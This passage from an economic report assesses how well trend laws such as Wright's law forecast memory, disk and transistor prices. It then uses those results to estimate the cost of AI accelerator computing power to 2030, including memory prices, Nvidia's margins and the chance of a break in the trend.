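The same forecast can be extended to 2026 with retail prices. DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons* lists main memory at about $30 a gigabyte in April 2010, and the average US price for a DDR5 kit in late November 2026 was about $21 a gigabyte. Consumer prices rose by roughly half over that period, so the 2010 price was about $45 in 2026 money. After inflation, the price of memory fell only by a factor of about 2.1 in sixteen and a half years.

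The long-run trend would have cut the price of memory by a factor of about 1,750, to 2.6 cents a gigabyte. The forecast error is 3.6 standard errors if shocks are independent and 2.6 if they are persistent. The starting price is uncertain because DigiPen lists a lower one, $22 in December 2009, but using that price would make the error larger.

The shortage of 2025 and 2026 explains only about a quarter of this error on a logarithmic scale. If retail prices rose about sixfold in the shortage, as contract prices did, memory would have cost about $3.50 a gigabyte without it, still about 140 times the forecast. Most of the error arose because prices fell more slowly after 2010, once memory cells had become hard to shrink cheaply.

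### Wright's law

A forecaster can also link cost to the amount produced instead of the date. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of making an aircraft fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law generalises this to other products:

cost = a·Q^ω

Here Q is cumulative production (all the units made so far), a is a constant and ω is a negative number. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^ω. Lafond and colleagues estimated ω at −0.68 for DRAM, so the price fell by about 38% with each doubling. The usual explanation is that companies learn by producing, although larger factories and research can also cut costs as production grows.

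Nagy and colleagues tested six cost trend laws on 62 technologies by using earlier data to forecast later costs that were already known. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a simple time trend was close behind. A law based on each year's production, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short periods. A model that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

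Lafond and colleagues tested 51 technologies and found that Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than a time trend. Their comparison favoured Wright's law because they gave it the actual production in the years being forecast. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, which would add error.

The two methods perform similarly because cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate. If that continuous yearly rate is r, Wright's law gives a steady yearly price change of μ = ωr, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. For DRAM, Lafond and colleagues put r at 0.634, which is growth of 88% a year. Multiplying by an ω of −0.68 gives −0.43, close to the −0.45 they measured directly.

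Adding up production over many years also smooths out its ups and downs. The growth rate of yearly DRAM production had a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.13 for cumulative production. Cumulative production therefore explained almost none of the yearly variation in DRAM prices. The unexplained variation had a standard deviation of 0.380 under Wright's law and 0.383 under a time trend.

The methods give different forecasts only when production growth changes. At the old value of ω, prices would fall 15% a year if cumulative production grew by about 27% a year instead of 88%. If growth did slow that much after 2010, Wright's law would describe the slower fall in prices well. But a forecaster in 2010 would have had to foresee the slower production growth.

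The slower price decline might also have slowed the growth in production, since people buy more memory when it is cheaper. Because cost and production affect each other, a close fit to Wright's law does not show how much producing more would lower the cost.

Recent work has extended Wright's law to new fields, but a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports that the cost of launching a kilogram into space fell about 0.34% for each 1% rise in the cumulative payload launched, or 21% per doubling. The relationship explains 79% of the variation in the logarithm of launch cost overall and 95% since the turn of the century. Both figures measure how well the curve fits the data used to estimate it. A hindcast would estimate the curve from earlier launches and then predict the cost of later ones.

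Forecasts for young technologies depend heavily on how researchers apply the law. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) studied electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Makers sell several types in several regions, and it is unclear whether experience with one lowers the cost of the others. If all makers learn from one another, each benefits from the world's total production, but if trade barriers keep them apart, each has much less experience to learn from. Atouife and Jenkins found that plausible assumptions led to widely different future costs, and recommended testing plans against several of them.

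### Progress in steps

According to DSHR's Blog, Sood and colleagues' step-and-wait model fit a wide range of technologies better than smooth curves did. For hard disks, whose steps came often, the choice of model made little difference. The estimated growth rate of disk density was 0.31 a year with the step model and 0.28 with a steady exponential.

The frequency of steps matters more when they are rare. Suppose two technologies improve at the same average rate, but one takes a small step every 1.25 years on average and the other takes a step eight times as large every ten years on average. If the steps come at random times, the chance of no step in eight years is about 0.2% for the first and 45% for the second. A buyer of the second could see no progress for eight years even though its long-run rate had not changed.

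Prices can be smoother than the technology behind them because old and new products are on sale together. In April 2013, Rosenthal compared the cheapest disks of each size at a US electronics shop:

| Capacity | Cheapest price per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 TB | $0.070 |
| 2 TB | $0.050 |
| 3 TB | $0.043 |
| 4 TB | $0.067 |

The newest drive, at 4 TB, cost more per gigabyte than the two sizes below it. A new generation usually starts expensive and becomes the best value only later, so prices fall gradually even when density jumps. Rosenthal therefore thought a continuous model was still suitable for planning storage costs. But overlapping generations can't smooth the price trend over a delay as long as the one for heat-assisted recording.

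### Are breaks rare enough to ignore?

Farmer and Lafond acknowledged that trends sometimes change abruptly and that their data contain several clear examples. They argued that such breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts, and that the errors they measured already include their effect. They also found that forecasts improved when they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes in their main comparison. Old data would have helped less if the drift had changed often.

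However, their main test could easily have missed moderate changes in drift. With only five past changes, the formula gives a variance of 20.8K² for an eight-year forecast, compared with 9.8K² for the 36 changes available for DRAM. Errors caused by something other than random yearly shocks can fall within this wider margin.

The sample also provides little evidence about computer hardware, because 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals and metals and only four are hardware (transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes). The table applies the same method to the three hardware technologies for which this report has given later prices or costs. It uses the drift and K that Farmer and Lafond estimated from each full series, and adjusts the actual falls for inflation.

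| Technology | Period | Median forecast | Actual fall | Standard errors off, independent shocks | Standard errors off, persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | 2010–2018 | 37-fold | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| DRAM | 2010–2026 | 1,750-fold | 2.1-fold | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Hard disks | 2012–2025 | 1,880-fold | 8.6-fold | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Transistors | 2013–2023 | 148-fold | 3.5-fold | 4.4 | 3.3 |

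The hard disk row uses the average price decline of 13% a year reported by Lauhoff and Shahidi. Starting the forecast in 2012, soon after the Thai floods, probably makes it look better than it should. The transistor row is the least certain because it uses the rough silicon costs of Apple's chips given earlier.

All three forecasts were far too optimistic. Even allowing for persistent shocks, the chance of costs falling more slowly than forecast by 2.6 standard errors or more should be less than 1%. Among 53 technologies, fewer than one such error would be expected over a given period, but all three of these hardware technologies had one.

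These three failures are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, because DRAM and transistors come from the same industry and faced some of the same manufacturing problems. The forecasts also start close to the slowdowns, and forecasts from 1990 would have done much better. But forecasters rarely know that a slowdown is coming, and these errors are large enough to show that the method understated the risk for computer hardware.

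Some forecasters have already stopped assuming that the cost of every energy technology will keep falling at a constant rate. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) takes its cost ranges from 2025 work by Baumgärtner and Farmer, the same Farmer who tested the random walk. They expect wind power to cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050, as it approaches a floor of about $35. They expect solar power to keep getting exponentially cheaper and reach $3 to $15 per megawatt-hour by then.

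Forecasts need a different correction for a temporary shock than for a change in the rate of decline. Ma and Patterson attribute the 2026 jump in memory prices to unexpected demand and expect the long-term decline in ordinary DRAM prices to resume. A random-walk forecast starts from the latest price, so the jump would raise the forecast for every later year by the same percentage. If Ma and Patterson are right, that forecast would be too high, but one that used the pre-2010 decline of 36% a year would again predict that prices fall too fast.

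## Forecasting what AI hardware will cost

Several well-known forecasts of AI progress depend on how fast computing gets cheaper. Their assumed rates have been roughly right so far, but rising memory prices make it risky to extend them to 2030.

### Cotra's assumption

*Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Her model multiplies the number of operations a dollar buys by the most anyone would spend on one training run, then compares the result with the computation needed, which falls as algorithms improve.

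Cotra assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year, up to a maximum gain of about two million times by 2100. Growth from 2008 to 2018 had been slower, but she gave some weight to the faster trend before it, which had lasted longer and continued through several changes of hardware. She also expected a one-off sixfold gain from specialising chips for AI. A factor of two would come from using 8-bit numbers and a factor of three from moving data more efficiently.

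Her rate has held up well. Speed per dollar grew between 30% and 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, depending on how one counts 4-bit arithmetic.

Her starting level was much too low. According to Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra made three corrections in 2022:

- She had used Nvidia's V100 as her reference chip, but the A100 did two to three times as much per dollar.
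- Large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed.
- Training runs had come to use about half of a chip's peak speed, up from a third.

Together these raise the number of operations per dollar by a factor of 6 to 13.5, equivalent to six to nine years of progress at her assumed rate. Her revised figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. Epoch AI's average for chips sold in late 2025 is about 4.1 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per dollar, if a chip runs for three years at half its peak speed. Including the cost of the rest of the data centre might halve that, so her revision was accurate to within about a factor of two.

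In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) forecast prices that imply operations per dollar will double every 4.1 years. Between 2025 and 2050, operations per dollar would grow about 1,000-fold at Cotra's rate and 68-fold at theirs. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090, mostly because of the figures for prices and spending.

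The superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too pessimistic by 2023. This was partly because the question asked about retail prices, but one team also reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article.

### Epoch's projection of physical limits

In 2022 Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* projected that GPU speed in 32-bit arithmetic would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a model fitted to 1,948 GPUs, transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all of the progress. The projection assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and that each core needed a minimum number of transistors. The median dates for reaching these limits were 2030 and 2033.

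It is too early to judge the dates. According to Nvidia's specifications, its RTX 5090 graphics card reached the bottom of that speed range in 2025, at about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

The projection is of little use for AI chips because it leaves out Tensor Cores. The B300 already does 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, more than twice the top of the projected range. The model also uses the names of process generations as a stand-in for transistor size, but those names no longer correspond to any measurement.

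*Predicting GPU Performance* does not forecast prices either. Its researchers said in a discussion of the article that they had wanted to forecast speed per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate. The article does give a limit of 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use, but this appears to be the total for a whole GPU. A GPU doing 10¹⁴ operations a second completes about 10²² in three years, so if it cost $1,000, the limit would be 10¹⁹ operations per dollar.

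### A 2025 model

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected AI computing power to 2027 for the AI 2027 scenario. He expected performance per unit of chip area to grow by a factor of 1.35 each year, and the total chip area produced to grow by a factor of 1.65. The table compares his estimate of the cost of one H100's computing power with the average purchase price of chips, calculated in 2025 dollars from Epoch AI's data.

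| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, total cost of ownership | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Epoch, chips only | $29,500 | $24,000 | $12,500 | | |

Dean's figures are higher because they cover more than the chip. They fell by half from 2023 to 2025, while chip prices fell by 58%, so his forecast for 2025 was good.

The forecast for 2027 looks harder to meet. It requires costs to fall another 40% in two years, while Nvidia has told large customers to expect server prices to rise more than 15% in early 2027. Dean correctly identified HBM as a bottleneck, but he modelled it as a limit on chip production, and a shortage also makes each chip more expensive.

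### Why to forecast each component

As the slower-improving components of a system take up more of its cost, its overall price falls more slowly, so a forecast should treat them separately. If memory costs M today and everything else costs R, and their prices fall by fractions m and r each year, the total after t years is

M(1 − m)^t + R(1 − r)^t

Suppose a system costs 100 units, of which memory is 30, and the cost of everything else falls 25% a year for five years. The table shows the total cost after five years for this system and for one in which memory starts at 63% of the total, its share of accelerator production cost in late 2025.

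| Memory price over five years | Total, memory starting at 30 | Memory's final share | Total, memory starting at 63 | Memory's final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 25% a year | 24 | 30% | 24 | 63% |
| Falls 15% a year | 30 | 44% | 37 | 76% |
| Stays flat | 47 | 64% | 72 | 88% |
| Doubles | 77 | 78% | 135 | 93% |

Extending the old 25% decline to the whole system would give an expected cost of 24. With today's cost shares and flat memory prices, the cost would be three times as high.

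The calculation assumes that each unit of computation needs a fixed amount of memory, but that amount has fallen. The growth rates Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips imply that memory capacity per unit of 16-bit speed fell about 24% a year. If that continued, memory costs per unit of computation would fall almost as fast as the other costs, even with flat memory prices.

From the H100 to the B300, however, memory per unit of speed rose by more than half, because memory capacity grew 3.6-fold and 16-bit speed only 2.3-fold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that memory per chip is also rising at Google, with the TPU v7. A fixed amount of memory per unit of speed is therefore a reasonable middle assumption.

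### An estimate for 2030

A forecast should first define exactly what is being predicted, which here is the price at the end of 2030, in 2025 dollars, of accelerators with the peak 16-bit speed of one H100. Fixing the format at 16 bits keeps a switch to shorter numbers from counting as a fall in price. A B200 costs about $32,000 and is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, so the speed of one H100 cost about $14,100 in 2025.

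Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the long-run doubling time of performance per dollar at about 2.5 years. At that rate, the price would fall to about $3,500 by 2030.

The next step is to separate production cost from price. Production cost is about $2,800 of the $14,100 price, including $1,275 for 84 gigabytes of HBM. The rest, about 80% of the price, is Nvidia's gross margin.

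The forecaster must then list how each part can still get cheaper. The cost of a transistor is falling 7% to 9% a year, according to the earlier estimates from wafer prices. The 16-bit arithmetic done by each transistor has risen about 8% a year since Tensor Cores arrived in 2017. If neither rate slows, the cost of the logic for a given amount of arithmetic will fall about 15% a year. Packaging and the other parts might get cheaper at the same rate, but this isn't guaranteed.

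Memory has fewer ways to improve. Dayo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no roadmap for significantly cutting DRAM's cost per byte within five years. HBM cost about $15 a gigabyte in the B200, and the midpoint of TrendForce's range for HBM4 in 2027 is $34. Prices could return to $15 by 2030 if the shortage ends. A drop to half that price would probably take a new technology such as 3D DRAM.

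Nvidia's margin could also shrink, because Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs directly to outside customers. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of two million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

The table combines these possibilities. In every case, all costs other than memory fall 15% a year.

| HBM price in 2030 | Price at 80% margin | Price at 70% margin | Price at 50% margin |
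|---|---|---|---|
| $7.50 a gigabyte | $6,600 | $4,400 | $2,600 |
| $15 a gigabyte | $9,800 | $6,500 | $3,900 |
| $34 a gigabyte | $17,800 | $11,800 | $7,100 |

Only one of the nine combinations is as cheap as the $3,500 from the old trend, and that one assumes both cheap memory and a much lower margin. A reasonable central estimate is $6,500, which assumes $15 memory and a 70% margin. On that estimate, the price would fall 14% a year and halve about every four and a half years.

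The range around this estimate should widen with time. Farmer and Lafond's relationship between speed of improvement and volatility gives a volatility (K) of 0.23 for the 2.5-year trend. With 15 past yearly changes, and squared errors doubled as in their tests, the 80% range after one year runs from the forecast divided by 1.5 to the forecast multiplied by 1.5. That factor grows to 2.9 after five years and 5.5 after ten. The range for 2030 is about $2,200 to $19,000.

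That formula understated the risk for DRAM, hard disks and transistors, so the forecast also needs a separate estimate of the chance that the trend will break. The seven trends compared earlier had six breaks in a combined 221 years of steady progress, or one every 37 years. At that rate, the chance of a break within five years is about 13%. This could be too high, because some of the trends were chosen because they broke. But AI chips depend on memory that is already scarce and have already got most of the gain available from matrix circuits, so about 20% seems a fair guess.

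If a break means that the 2030 price is centred on its 2025 level, with the same spread, the combined forecast has a median of about $7,500 and an 80% range of $2,400 to $24,000. There is about a one in four chance that this computing power will cost more in 2030 than in 2025, and a one in five chance that its price will fall at least as far as the old trend implies. If the chance of a break were 40% instead of 20%, the chance of a higher price would rise only from 24% to 31%, because the range was already wide.

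### Using less hardware for the same result

The price of a fixed amount of computation can stay flat while AI services get much cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of generating a token at the same level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. That is about 70% a year, much faster than the fall in hardware prices. Cheaper hardware and any cuts in sellers' margins contributed, but most of the fall must have come from elsewhere, such as smaller models that perform as well as older, larger ones. The size of the fall varied across tasks.

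This efficiency does not necessarily reduce demand for memory, because companies may respond by using more AI. A buyer who needs a fixed result keeps all the savings, but a company that wants the most capable model it can afford will spend them on a larger one.

Designers can also replace expensive components. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points to chips from Groq and Cerebras that keep data in SRAM on the processor and use no HBM. Groq's chip can move 150 terabytes a second, roughly 15 times as much as a B200. But SRAM takes up much more silicon per bit than DRAM, so each chip holds far less data and a large model has to be spread over many of them. These chips suit customers who will pay for fast answers but are a poor replacement for HBM where capacity matters most.

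Dayo and colleagues suggest using memory more fully, even if that leaves some processing power idle. Their design gives each processor a small private memory very close to it and keeps bulk data in ordinary DRAM. This reverses the usual priority of keeping processors busy, which made sense when memory was the cheaper part.

A forecast that assumes a chip's mix of components will stay the same tends to exaggerate how much one expensive part affects the total cost, especially over periods long enough to redesign the chip.

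### Do hardware prices matter while spending grows?

So far companies have responded to higher component prices by raising their budgets. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planned capital spending of $190 billion for its 2026 financial year included about $25 billion for higher component prices. Meta raised its 2026 capital spending range by $10 billion, also citing higher component prices.

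Some writers conclude that hardware prices hardly affect AI progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's forecast depended on Moore's law continuing. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, replied that Moore's law "didn't end up mattering very much". Cotra's estimates were close for prices and spending but far too low for algorithms, which improved about 200% a year rather than the 30% she expected. With hardware and algorithms combined, the effective computing power behind the largest training runs grew 10.7-fold a year. If price-performance grew about 39% a year, it contributed about a seventh of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

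Company spending supports this view in the short run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If each dollar also bought 40% more computing power every year, Anthropic's computing power would grow tenfold in 16 months. If prices stopped falling, the same growth would take 20 months.

But spending can't keep growing at that rate for long. If Anthropic's annual spending quadrupled every year for four more years, it would go from about $40 billion to $10 trillion, roughly a third of the current US economy. Once spending levels off, companies can get more computing power only as fast as it gets cheaper.

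*Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the raw computing power of the largest training systems rose about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year, while price-performance improved only 1.39-fold a year. A tenfold increase in computing power takes 1.8 years at the 3.55-fold rate, but would take seven years from price-performance gains alone. It would take 15 years if prices fall only 14% a year, as in the central estimate for 2030.

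Better algorithms could keep AI improving in the meantime, but researchers need computing power to find them. Dean expected the leading AI company in 2027 to use 35% of its computing power for research experiments. Expensive hardware would therefore slow some of the algorithmic progress that is expected to make up for it.
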